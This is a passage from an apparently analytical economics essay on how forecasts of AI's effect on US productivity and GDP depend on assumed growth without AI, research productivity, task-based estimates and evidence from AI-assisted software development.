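These shortfalls assume that capital has fully adjusted. If the capital stock didn't respond, GDP would fall short by only as much as TFP. Korinek and colleagues assume a partial response for the years to 2030, and their equations imply a multiplier of about 1.5. Because the shortfall grows slowly, capital has time to adjust, so 1.67 is a reasonable multiplier for a 25-year forecast as long as the cost of capital stays the same.

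Capital per unit of output may not stay the same. Philippon predicts that real interest rates will fall if TFP grows linearly, and cheaper finance would encourage more investment. Suppose research grows 1 percent a year, so that growth in output per worker falls from 1.67 to 1.14 percent over 25 years, and the return investors require falls by the same half a percentage point. Korinek and colleagues put the annual cost of capital, including depreciation, at 11.5 percent of its value. That cost would fall to about 11.0 percent, firms would use nearly 5 percent more capital per unit of output, and GDP would be about 3 log points higher than in the table. The GDP shortfall would then be 4.6 log points instead of 7.7, no larger than the TFP shortfall. Required returns might fall by less, particularly if world markets set them, but the table's ratio of GDP shortfall to TFP shortfall, 1.67, is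 probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

A TFP gain from AI raises GDP more than an ordinary TFP gain of the same size, because automation shifts work from people to capital and so increases firms' demand for capital. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP by 3.1 percent by 2030 but GDP by 8.3 percent. The GDP gain ranges from 6.4 percent if the supply of capital responds weakly to 10.0 percent if it responds fully. AI could therefore offset all of a GDP shortfall but only part of the TFP shortfall behind it. A forecaster who compares AI's effect on GDP with a shortfall in TFP will overstate the share of the shortfall that AI offsets by more than a factor of two.

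### Sensitivity to the starting growth rate

The example starts at 1 percent because TFP has grown at about that rate since 2019. It grew 0.6 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, and somewhat more than 1.5 percent a year during the 1995–2004 revival. The next table repeats the 25-year calculation from different starting rates, measuring each shortfall against an exponential path with the same starting rate.

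| Starting growth, % | Rise in TFP if exponential, log points | Shortfall if linear | Shortfall if research grows 1% a year | Shortfall if research is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 12.6 |

Faster growth slows sooner, so the shortfalls rise much more than in proportion to the starting rate. When TFP growth starts at 0.6 percent, the choice of trend makes little difference, because research growth of 1 percent a year can sustain TFP growth of about 0.3 percent indefinitely, which leaves less room for growth to fall.

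The starting rate matters more than the trend. Starting at 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent lowers the exponential path by 10 log points after 25 years, more than the largest shortfall in the original example. Starting at 0.8 percent lowers it by 5 log points, slightly more than the shortfall when research growth drops to 1 percent a year.

The starting rate is hard to estimate. Annual TFP growth has had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points since World War II. If the variations are independent, a six-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and a 25-year average has a standard error of about 0.24. Over a 25-year forecast, an error of 0.24 points adds up to 6 log points. Averaging over more years reduces the noise, but if growth has been falling, it also includes earlier years when growth was faster. A forecaster who believes in a slowing trend should therefore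 fit the trend to the long record and take today's growth rate from it, instead of using a simple average.

### Sensitivity to β

Changing β within the range of estimates for the whole economy has less effect than one might expect. The published value from Bloom and colleagues is 3.1, while their 2017 working paper gives 3.4. If the slowdown in TFP had causes unrelated to research, the value would be about 2.5. The shortfalls below are for 25 years, with growth starting at 1 percent. A negative number means TFP ends up above the exponential path.

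| β | Shortfall if research grows 1% a year, log points | Shortfall if research is constant, log points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | −2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

Changing β from 2.5 to 3.4 changes either shortfall by about one and a half log points. A β of 1 or less would change the conclusion, because research growth of 1 percent would then be enough to keep TFP growing at 1 percent or faster. In the 2017 paper, Bloom and colleagues found values between 0.9 and 1.8 for listed companies, but these relate a firm's research to its own growth in sales, employment or market value, not to TFP. For the economy as a whole, a β of 1 is hard to reconcile with how much research has grown.

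The value of β also depends on the units. Korinek and colleagues start from the same estimate of 3.1 but use 2.86 in their model, because they measure technology by how much it raises the productivity of labour, and they measure research in goods instead of researchers. Their measure of technology grows 1.67 percent a year when TFP grows 1 percent. To sustain that growth, research measured in goods has to grow 4.8 percent a year, compared with 3.1 percent for the number of researchers. Both versions give the same path, but combining a β of 2.86 with a count of researchers would give the wrong one.

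### Comparing a forecast with the last decade

A common way to estimate AI's effect on growth is to take a forecast of growth with AI and subtract average growth over the last ten years. This assumes that growth without AI would stay at that average, so it understates AI's effect if growth would have slowed anyway.

On a linear path that is growing 1 percent today, TFP grew an average of 1.05 percent a year over the past decade and will grow 0.95 percent a year over the next. Growth falls by 0.1 percentage points even if AI does nothing. Subtracting the past decade's average from the next decade's growth would therefore understate AI's contribution by 1.0 log point over ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. This error is about twice the shortfall in the first table because the past decade's average is roughly the growth rate of five years ago, which was higher than today's.

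A forecaster can also credit AI with too much growth. Using the 2007–2019 average of 0.6 percent as the no-AI path would attribute to AI about 3.5 log points of growth over the next decade that the linear path includes without it. Recent averages may already include some effect of AI, and subtracting them would then remove part of the effect the forecaster is trying to measure.

GDP forecasts also need to be compared with growth without AI, rather than with today's growth, to show how much AI adds. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and AI experts. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the forecasters expect GDP growth "similar to today's", but 3.5 percent a year by 2050 if AI capabilities advance extremely rapidly by 2030. Compared with the GDP growth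 rates calculated above for year 25, rapid AI progress adds 1.5 percentage points if TFP is exponential, 1.8 if it is linear, and as much as 2.2 if research is constant. Compared with the 2025 growth rate of 2.4 percent, which the summary gives alongside the forecast, it would appear to add only 1.1 points.

The central forecast is even easier to misread. If growth "similar to today's" means 2.4 percent in 2050, AI could be adding anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year, depending on the trend assumed for growth without AI. An addition of 1.1 points would be a major economic effect.

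Disagreement between forecasters is hard to interpret for the same reason. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about how fast AI will progress. According to the summary, only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts is between scenarios of AI progress. Some of the remaining disagreement may have nothing to do with AI. A forecast of GDP growth combines AI's effect with growth from everything else. The four paths differ by 0.7 percentage points in GDP growth after 25 years, so two experts who agree exactly about what AI will add could still give forecasts that far apart.

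## What published forecasts assume would happen without AI

Most forecasts of the American economy now include some effect from AI, but few specify what they assume would happen without it. Korinek and colleagues state their assumption, but readers have to use other numbers to work out what CBO and the economists in a large survey by Karger and colleagues assume.

| Forecast | Growth without AI, percent a year | Basis |
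|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | TFP 1.0, GDP 2.0 (to 2030) | Stated |
| CBO | Potential GDP about 1.8 (2026–2036), business TFP roughly 0.8 to 1.1 | Inferred by removing CBO's AI term |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | GDP no more than about 2.2 | Inferred from forecasts for different AI scenarios |

### CBO's baseline and its AI term

CBO projects potential GDP from estimates of the labour force, the capital stock and TFP in businesses outside farming. For TFP, it adjusts a 25-year average for significant departures from the past, the method Betz described in July 2025. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, CBO's forecast now assumes that generative AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036. Lawder and Cowan give the same figure as a boost to GDP in a news report on the forecast. The annual additions total about 1 percent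 by 2036.

If the 0.1 points refer to output, potential GDP without AI grows 2.0 percent a year to 2030 and 1.7 percent after that. If they refer to TFP and capital adjusts fully, AI adds about 0.17 points to GDP growth, and growth without AI is a little over 1.9 percent a year to 2030 and 1.6 percent after that.

There are two rough ways to estimate the TFP growth behind these figures. Repeating CBO's averaging with BLS data gives about 0.8 percent a year for 2001–2025 if every year counts equally. The second way starts from potential GDP, which grows an average of 1.9 percent a year over 2026–2036. If the labour force grows 0.4 percent a year and capital grows as fast as output, TFP in the whole economy grows (1.9 − 0.4) × 0.6, or 0.9 percent a year. Nearly all of that has to come from business, because statisticians measure most government output by its cost. Businesses outside farming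 produce about three quarters of GDP, so their TFP would grow about 1.2 percent a year, or 1.1 percent without AI.

Different definitions of TFP probably explain much of the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 percent. CBO seems to include workers' education and experience in TFP, since it expects recent immigration to lower TFP by changing the mix of workers. BLS counts education and experience as labour input, and they contributed 0.4 points in 2025.

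AI's contribution is hard to see in CBO's headline numbers. In February, CBO (2026) projected about the same GDP growth for later years as it had in January 2025, because some changes raised its forecast and others lowered it. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO describes AI as an "offsetting factor" to slower growth in the labour force. In a shorter forecast published in January, CBO (2026) expected AI adoption to support growth in 2027 and 2028, but still projected GDP growth of only 1.8 percent a year.

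Removing the productivity term also leaves some of AI's effect in the baseline. According to Fortune, CBO expects business investment to grow 3.9 percent this year, largely because companies are building data centres and buying computers for AI. This spending raises GDP by adding to capital, not by raising TFP. Without AI, some of the money would have gone into other investments, but probably not all of it.

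A more serious problem is that an average of past growth does not account for a slowing trend. If productivity rises by the same amount each year and is growing 1 percent today, its average growth over the past 25 years is 1.15 percent. A forecaster who extended that average would overestimate growth without AI over the next ten years by 0.2 percentage points a year, twice CBO's AI term. The error would be smaller if the average gives more weight to recent years.

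CBO takes some account of research. When it assessed a tax and spending bill the House passed in 2025, it expected tax incentives for research to raise TFP and changes in immigration policy to lower it by reducing the number of people in science and engineering. But these adjustments are for changes in policy and don't allow for each further gain in TFP taking more research than the last.

CBO may have changed its method since Betz described it. He said the agency was looking for better ways to combine the effects of recent policies with its basic TFP model, and CBO put TFP forecasting first on the agenda for its economic advisers' meeting in October 2025 (CBO 2025).

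In *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), the Trump White House forecasts GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over eleven years, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent. The headline figure doesn't show how much growth the administration expects without AI. It could agree with CBO about growth without AI and expect AI to add 1.3 points a year, or it could expect most of the extra growth to come from its own policies.

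### The research needed to keep TFP growing at 1 percent

Korinek and colleagues base their assumption of 1 percent TFP growth on the postwar record, but the average depends on which years are included. In the BLS data, TFP growth averages about 1.2 percent a year for 1948–2023 and only 0.8 percent for 1973–2023.

Unlike a simple average, their path takes account of falling research productivity, using the β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues. That is why research's share of GDP has to keep rising. An appendix to their paper derives the rate in four steps:

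1. Their model measures technology by how much it raises the productivity of labour. A 1 percent rise in that measure is a 0.6 percent rise in TFP, so it makes further gains 0.6 × 3.1, or 1.86 percent, harder.
2. Researchers' pay rises with the productivity of labour, so a given budget then hires 1 percent fewer of them. Adding this to the 1.86 percent gives 2.86 percent.
3. Technology in these units grows 1.67 percent a year, so research spending has to grow 2.86 × 1.67, or 4.8 percent a year after inflation.
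4. GDP grows 2 percent a year, so research's share of GDP has to grow 4.8 − 2.0, or 2.8 percent a year.

With g for the growth of labour productivity and n for the growth of the labour force, the result is

growth of research's share = 2.86 · g − (g + n)

Slower growth in the labour force makes the requirement harder to meet, because a larger share of workers has to do research. Korinek and colleagues run their scenarios only to 2030. The table extends the calculation to 2050, starting from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024, and adds some other assumptions.

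| TFP growth to maintain, % a year | Labour force growth, % a year | Research share in 2030, % of GDP | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Korinek and colleagues) | 0.33 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The assumptions of Korinek and colleagues imply that the United States would have 2.2 times as many researchers in 2050 as in 2024 and would spend about 3.5 times as much on research. About an eighth of GDP growth over those years would go into research. Even TFP growth of 0.6 percent a year would require the share of GDP spent on research to rise by half.

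Raising the share would be expensive, but it could pay for itself. If the share stayed at 3.5 percent, TFP would be 5.9 log points lower after 25 years and GDP as much as 9.8 log points lower. With the rising share, the economy would still have about 6 percent more output left after paying for the extra research. However, much of the cost would come years before the benefit, which other countries would share. In the model, a tax on households pays for research, but in practice companies pay for much of it, and they have little reason to spend more on discoveries that mostly help others.

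It is therefore far from certain that the share will rise this fast. Korinek and colleagues assume that the number of researchers grows by 3.1 percent a year. They note that this matches the postwar record, but it is well above the more recent American rate of 2.1 percent.

This hardly matters for their purposes. If research's share of GDP stayed at 3.5 percent, TFP would be only about 0.4 log points lower by 2030. They also assume the same share with and without AI, so it cancels out when they compare the two economies. Anyone who extends their 1 percent path to 2050 must make the much stronger assumption that the country will double the share of its income spent on research.

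### What economists expect in different AI scenarios

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments), and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. Participating economists were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to responses from underrepresented groups.

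Participants forecast GDP growth, TFP growth and other measures for 2030 and 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows the median GDP growth forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
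| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

None of these forecasts is for an economy without AI. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day and write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student.

The forecasts suggest an upper limit for growth without AI, which should be no higher than growth with slow AI progress. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. A consistent forecaster's overall growth forecast is the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by probability. The economists expected moderate progress to bring at least as much growth as their overall forecast of 2.5 percent, so growth with slow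 progress can't be much more than 2.2 percent in 2025–2029 or 2.1 percent in 2045–2049. This limit is rough because medians from a group don't average exactly as one person's forecasts would.

Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to compare the economists' forecasts with those of government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect GDP to grow 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The economists' forecasts are 0.5 and 0.8 points higher. Those gaps would equal AI's contribution only if the other forecasts included no growth from AI and the economists agreed with them about everything else. CBO's forecast does include some growth from AI, which would make the gap understate AI's contribution. If the economists expect faster growth than the other forecasters even without AI, the gap would overstate it.

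Participants gave reasons for expecting growth to stay close to its recent rate. Some, such as slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure, concern AI. Others, including an ageing population and historical growth rates, also apply to growth without it. Karger and colleagues don't list falling research productivity among the main reasons.

The survey results do separate AI from other causes of change in the labour force. Experts expect that, if AI progress is rapid, the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and they attribute about half of the decline to AI. That implies a fall to about 58.5 percent without AI, which would lower GDP growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

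In December 2025, the Conference Board, a business research organisation, also projected a slowdown driven mainly by demography. Such a slowdown creates no TFP shortfall, though AI could still raise GDP enough to make up for the missing workers.

### Does the past trend already include technologies like AI?

A forecaster who extends a historical trend and then adds AI may count some growth twice. Over the 25 years in CBO's average, businesses adopted broadband, smartphones, cloud computing and earlier forms of machine learning. If AI is the next technology in this sequence, part of its contribution may replace growth from those earlier technologies, which the average already includes.

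Suppose TFP has grown 1 percent a year, with 0.4 points from computing and 0.6 points from everything else, and AI will add 0.4 points. If older computing technologies would keep adding 0.4 points, growth without AI would be 1 percent, and AI raises it above the trend to 1.4 percent. If their gains have run out, growth without AI would be 0.6 percent, and AI keeps growth at its past rate of 1 percent.

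CBO adds only significant departures from the past, which should limit double counting but makes the AI term harder to interpret. If the 0.1 points for AI are only what it adds beyond ordinary technological progress, removing them leaves a forecast in which other technologies contribute as much as they did over the past 25 years. Growth without AI could be lower than this forecast.

The average also includes the last four years of the 1995–2004 computing boom. TFP grew about one percentage point a year faster during the boom than in the following 19 years, so those four years raise an unweighted average for 2001–2025 by about 0.16 percentage points, which is more than CBO adds for AI. A trend based on the years after 2004 would be less affected by the boom.

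Generative AI probably accounts for very little of the past trend. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. The trend will include more of AI's effect as CBO's 25-year window moves forward. If AI adds one percentage point to growth every year from 2026 to 2036, an unweighted 25-year average in 2036 will include 0.44 points of that effect. A forecaster who then adds AI's whole effect to that average will count almost half of it twice.

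### What freezing automation in 1950 would have done

Historical accounting by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti gives the strongest reason to think that the trend depends on new technology like AI. They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and find that nearly all TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950.

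Machines improve much faster than people, so an economy gains by giving them more of the work. If automation stops, machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do, but those tasks become such a small part of total costs that further improvement barely helps the economy.

If machines do tasks that account for 40 percent of costs, and these tasks get 5 percent cheaper every year while the rest stay the same price, total costs at first fall 2 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so cheaper machine work replaces little human work. Machine tasks would then shrink to about 10 percent of costs after 73 years, the time from 1950 to 2023, and total costs would fall only 0.5 percent a year. To keep total costs falling 2 percent a year, machines would have to keep taking over enough new tasks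 to hold their share of costs at 40 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are even poorer substitutes, which makes growth fade faster.

If automation continues mainly through AI, growth without AI would fade much as it would if automation were frozen. AI could then account for much of future growth even if TFP grew no faster than before. But removing AI is less drastic than freezing automation, because companies would keep finding new uses for ordinary software and industrial robots. Growth in the frozen economy is therefore better treated as a lower limit on growth without AI than as an estimate of it.

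Even a complete stop to automation would take decades to have a large effect. If productivity growth in the example starts at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, stopping automation leaves productivity about 0.4 log points short after ten years and 2.3 after 25. The linear path falls short by similar amounts, 0.5 and 2.7 log points. The shortfall would be larger with less substitution between tasks.

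Charles Jones also worked with Korinek on the scenarios, which treat growth without AI quite differently. In the scenarios' economy without AI, machines take over no further tasks, yet TFP keeps growing at 1 percent because new ideas make workers more productive at every task. Jones and Tonetti's accounting suggests that little of America's past growth came that way. The two are consistent if "ideas" stands for every source of productivity growth, including ordinary automation. That is a reasonable simplification for a forecast to 2030, but it means the scenarios can't show how much automation would continue without AI.

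For the next ten years, adding AI's effect to the trend seems reasonable, provided the trend allows for some slowing. Existing technologies will keep spreading, and ten years is too short for slower research or slower automation to lower TFP much. Over 25 years, it is much less safe to assume that other technologies would have sustained the trend without AI.

The effect of CBO's AI term on growth depends on the path TFP would follow without it. If the term raises TFP by about 1 log point over ten years, that gain is about twice the shortfall on the linear path, roughly equal to the shortfall if research grows 1 percent a year, and about three quarters of the shortfall if research stays constant. In the last case, TFP growth still slows.

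## AI's contribution through the production of goods and services

The 0.1 percentage points a year that CBO adds for AI is close to the bottom of the published range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 forecasts, in which AI adds from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. The highest come from models in which AI eventually takes over nearly all work. Many of the others multiply the same few factors, and they differ because forecasters chose different values for those factors.

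### The task-based method

Forecasters who use this method treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and estimate how much AI lowers the cost of doing them. In the notation of Korinek and colleagues,

TFP gain ≈ m × d × a × s_L

- m is the share of tasks that AI can affect, weighted by what employers pay for them.
- d is the share of that work that people actually do with AI or hand over to it.
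- a is the saving each time they use it, in log units.
- s_L is labour's share of income.

Suppose AI can affect 30 percent of paid work, and people use it for 40 percent of that. AI is then used in 12 percent of all paid work. If it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 log units, labour costs across the economy fall by 0.12 × 0.45, or 5.4 percent. Labour is 60 percent of total costs, so total costs fall by about 3.2 percent. The economy can then produce the same output with about 3.2 percent less labour and capital, which is equivalent to a 3.2 percent rise in TFP.

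It makes no difference to this result whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, because only the saving counts.

### Hulten's theorem and where it fails

The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the saving times that activity's share of total spending. A forecaster doesn't need to know where the freed workers go, because if markets work well, an extra worker is worth about the same everywhere, and moving a few between jobs has almost no further effect on output. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem to AI, and several other forecasters then used its formula.

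The theorem is exact only for small changes. When a task gets much cheaper, its share of spending changes, so further savings on it add more or less to the total gain. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a task's share of costs falls as it gets cheaper, and the simple formula overstates the gain. In the example above, the exact gain is 2.9 log points, while the formula gives 3.2.

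The simple formula's error grows with the cost saving. If AI did 30 percent of all paid work at no cost, the simple formula would give an infinite gain in TFP, but the exact one would give a gain of 49 percent, because people would still have to do the other 70 percent of the work.

The formula can also be wrong if the economy is not efficient. If a few companies control AI and keep new firms out, or if displaced workers stay unemployed, the economy loses some of the benefit. The formula can underestimate the benefit too, because it counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out better and new products.

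### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply the method to three scenarios. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of paid work, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude in their jobs. They estimate that people were using AI for 10 percent of that work, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. (Anthropic's research institute published the paper.) The values for 2030 are assumptions.

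| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Saving per use, log units | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TFP gain from multiplying these, log points | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| TFP gain in the full model, % | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Increase in the capital stock, % | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
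| GDP gain, % | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |

The simple formula works well for the first two scenarios. In the extreme scenario, 14.4 log points would be a gain of 15.5 percent, about two percentage points more than the full model gives. The full model also includes a small contribution from faster research.

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario, and nearly all of the difference comes from extra capital. Capital's share of income is 40 percent, so in the modest scenario, where TFP rises by 0.7 percent and capital by 2.3 percent, GDP rises by 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3, or 1.6 percent. The same calculation gives about 8.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 36 percent in the extreme one. These estimates are somewhat too high, mainly because they leave out the rise in unemployment, which reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario.

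Capital grows so much because all the money a firm spends on an automated task goes to capital, even if the saving is small. To first order, output per worker in the substantial scenario changes as follows:

- It rises by 5.4 log points from the cost saving itself, once the economy has added capital in the usual proportion.
- It rises by another 6.8 because machines take over work from people. This is net of new tasks for people, which replace a quarter of those they lose.
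- It falls by 2.0 because spending shifts back towards human work, which has become relatively expensive.
- It falls by 1.5 because the extra demand makes capital more expensive.

Higher unemployment reduces the total from about 8.6 log points to the model's 8.0, or 8.3 percent. If AI only assisted workers and never replaced them, the TFP gain would be the same, but GDP would rise by about 5 percent.

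A GDP gain from extra capital is also worth less to the public than a TFP gain of the same size, because someone has to pay for the capital and replace it as it wears out. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth 3.5 times annual GDP and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. With 13.8 percent more capital, the economy would spend an extra 2.4 percent of GDP on replacement, which is more than a quarter of the 8.3 percent gain.

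### Why the estimates differ

The best-known low estimate is Acemoglu's, at about 0.7 percent over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses his formula but changes three of the four inputs, and gets a gain almost ten times as large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, falls between them with an estimate of 1.5 percent by 2035.

| | Work AI can affect | Share of it done with AI | Saving per use | TFP gain | Inputs that rest on older AI |
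|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% in ten years | All three |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | 23%, eventually | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 | Share done with AI, starting saving |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years | Saving |

Acemoglu multiplies by a labour share of 57 percent, as do Aghion and Bunel. Penn Wharton treats the affected share of labour income as an equal share of GDP, so it omits this fourth term, which raises its result.

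**The share of work AI can affect** accounts for about half of the gap, measured in logs, between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study that rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the human abilities each job requires. That study gives a share of work, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. This part of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as exposure to AI, and has little to do with what later models can do, since both forecasts first appeared in 2024.

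However, the 2023 ratings are out of date. They describe GPT-4-generation models, and AI agents can now carry out many tasks that those models could only help with.

**Share of that work done with AI.** Acemoglu's 23 percent is even weaker evidence. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that replacing workers with AI would be profitable for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it considered, at the costs of the time. Using this number for the next ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper over that period. The same study projected that in ten years the share would rise to about 50 percent, the figure Aghion and Bunel use, if costs fell 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halved every year. According to Cunningham, Penn Wharton also uses 23 percent, as the share of affected tasks that firms will ever automate profitably. That makes its long-run forecast look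 too low.

Some forecasts leave out the share of workers who benefit from AI. Cunningham quotes a 2023 essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which calculates that if AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, the total gain is 18 percent. This is correct only if every cognitive worker gets the full benefit.

Forecasters take their figure for the saving per use of AI from trials in which some workers got an AI tool and others didn't. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven such studies.

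| Task | When the study took place | Reported effect | Effect as extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2020–2021 | 15% more output | 15% |
| Coding, freelancers | 2022 | 56% less time | 126% |
| Professional writing | 2022 | 40% less time | 67% |
| Consulting | 2023 | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Email and text tasks | 2023 | 29% less time | 41% |
| Coding, three companies | 2022–2023 | 26% more output | 26% |
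| Coding, Ant Group | 2023 | 0.53 log units more output | 70% |

The last column matters because a given percentage of time saved yields a larger percentage of extra output. A worker who needs 40 percent less time per document can write 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as many. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of a 14 percent rise in output and a 40 percent cut in time. Averaging the logs of the two output ratios, 1.14 and 1.67, gives 0.32 instead, which would raise his estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 percent.

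A bigger problem is that all seven studies tested tools from 2023 or earlier, and most of the coding tools did little more than finish lines that a programmer had started. The average effect in the last column is about 55 percent, almost the same as the 57 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 in their middle scenario, "substantial". That scenario therefore requires firms to match the trial results in ordinary use, but not to exceed them. Acemoglu, by contrast, argues that trials tend to cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn and that harder tasks will bring smaller savings. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

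### Estimates by industry

Several estimates by Filippucci and co-authors do not use a single average for the whole economy. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth for a decade. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) put the gain at up to 0.9 points, based on separate projections for 65 industries. They assume a saving of 30 percent per use, which they call conservative. This figure is also based on the trials above.

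Their work on the G7 countries, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives a range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for labour productivity in countries like the United States, depending on how fast firms adopt AI. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the disagreement.

Looking at industries separately adds two effects that a single multiplication leaves out. When one industry's products get cheaper, the industries that buy them save money too, which raises the total. But if people don't buy much more of what has become cheap, a growing share of spending goes to industries where AI has done little, such as those that rely on manual work. Economists call this drag on growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Filippucci and colleagues show in a simple model that keeping workers in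 the fast-improving industries would slow growth further, because those industries would produce more than people wanted and their prices would collapse.

Aghion and Bunel also made estimates by comparing AI with earlier technologies instead of analysing tasks. If AI matches the American computing boom, it adds 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3. These correspond to perhaps 0.5 and 0.8 points of TFP growth, close to their task-based estimate of 0.68. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the comparison assumes that AI is as important as those technologies, and whether it is is what a forecaster most wants to know.

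### From faster tasks to more output

All these estimates assume that savings on tasks turn into output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this assumption in software, where AI has advanced furthest and each stage of production leaves a record.

They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time may have been using it privately. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work on their own, produced:

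- 17 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of changes (a rise of 180 percent)
- 2.5 times as many pull requests, in which a developer submits changes for review
- 1.5 times as many projects worked on
- 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install

Commits rose by about 40 percent with autocomplete alone, so the newer tools have had much larger effects than those in the early trials. This isn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt AI just as they start a busy period. But adopters and the comparison group showed no difference in trend before adoption, and the autocomplete results could be checked against an earlier field experiment. However, one randomised trial of agents found that they slowed experienced developers by 19 percent.

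Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and faster coding is a poor substitute for that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, lower than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks.

How much this limits output depends on whether workers can switch tasks. Suppose writing code and reviewing it each make up half the cost of software, and AI makes writing 2.8 times as productive. Hulten's formula predicts 67 percent more software. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two tasks, the exact increase is 52 percent if programmers can move from writing to reviewing. If the amount of reviewing stays the same, the increase is only 24 percent, and even infinitely fast coding could not raise it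 above 26 percent. The cost shares are invented, but the measured 30 percent rise in releases looks more like the second case. If so, output may rise further as companies reorganise.

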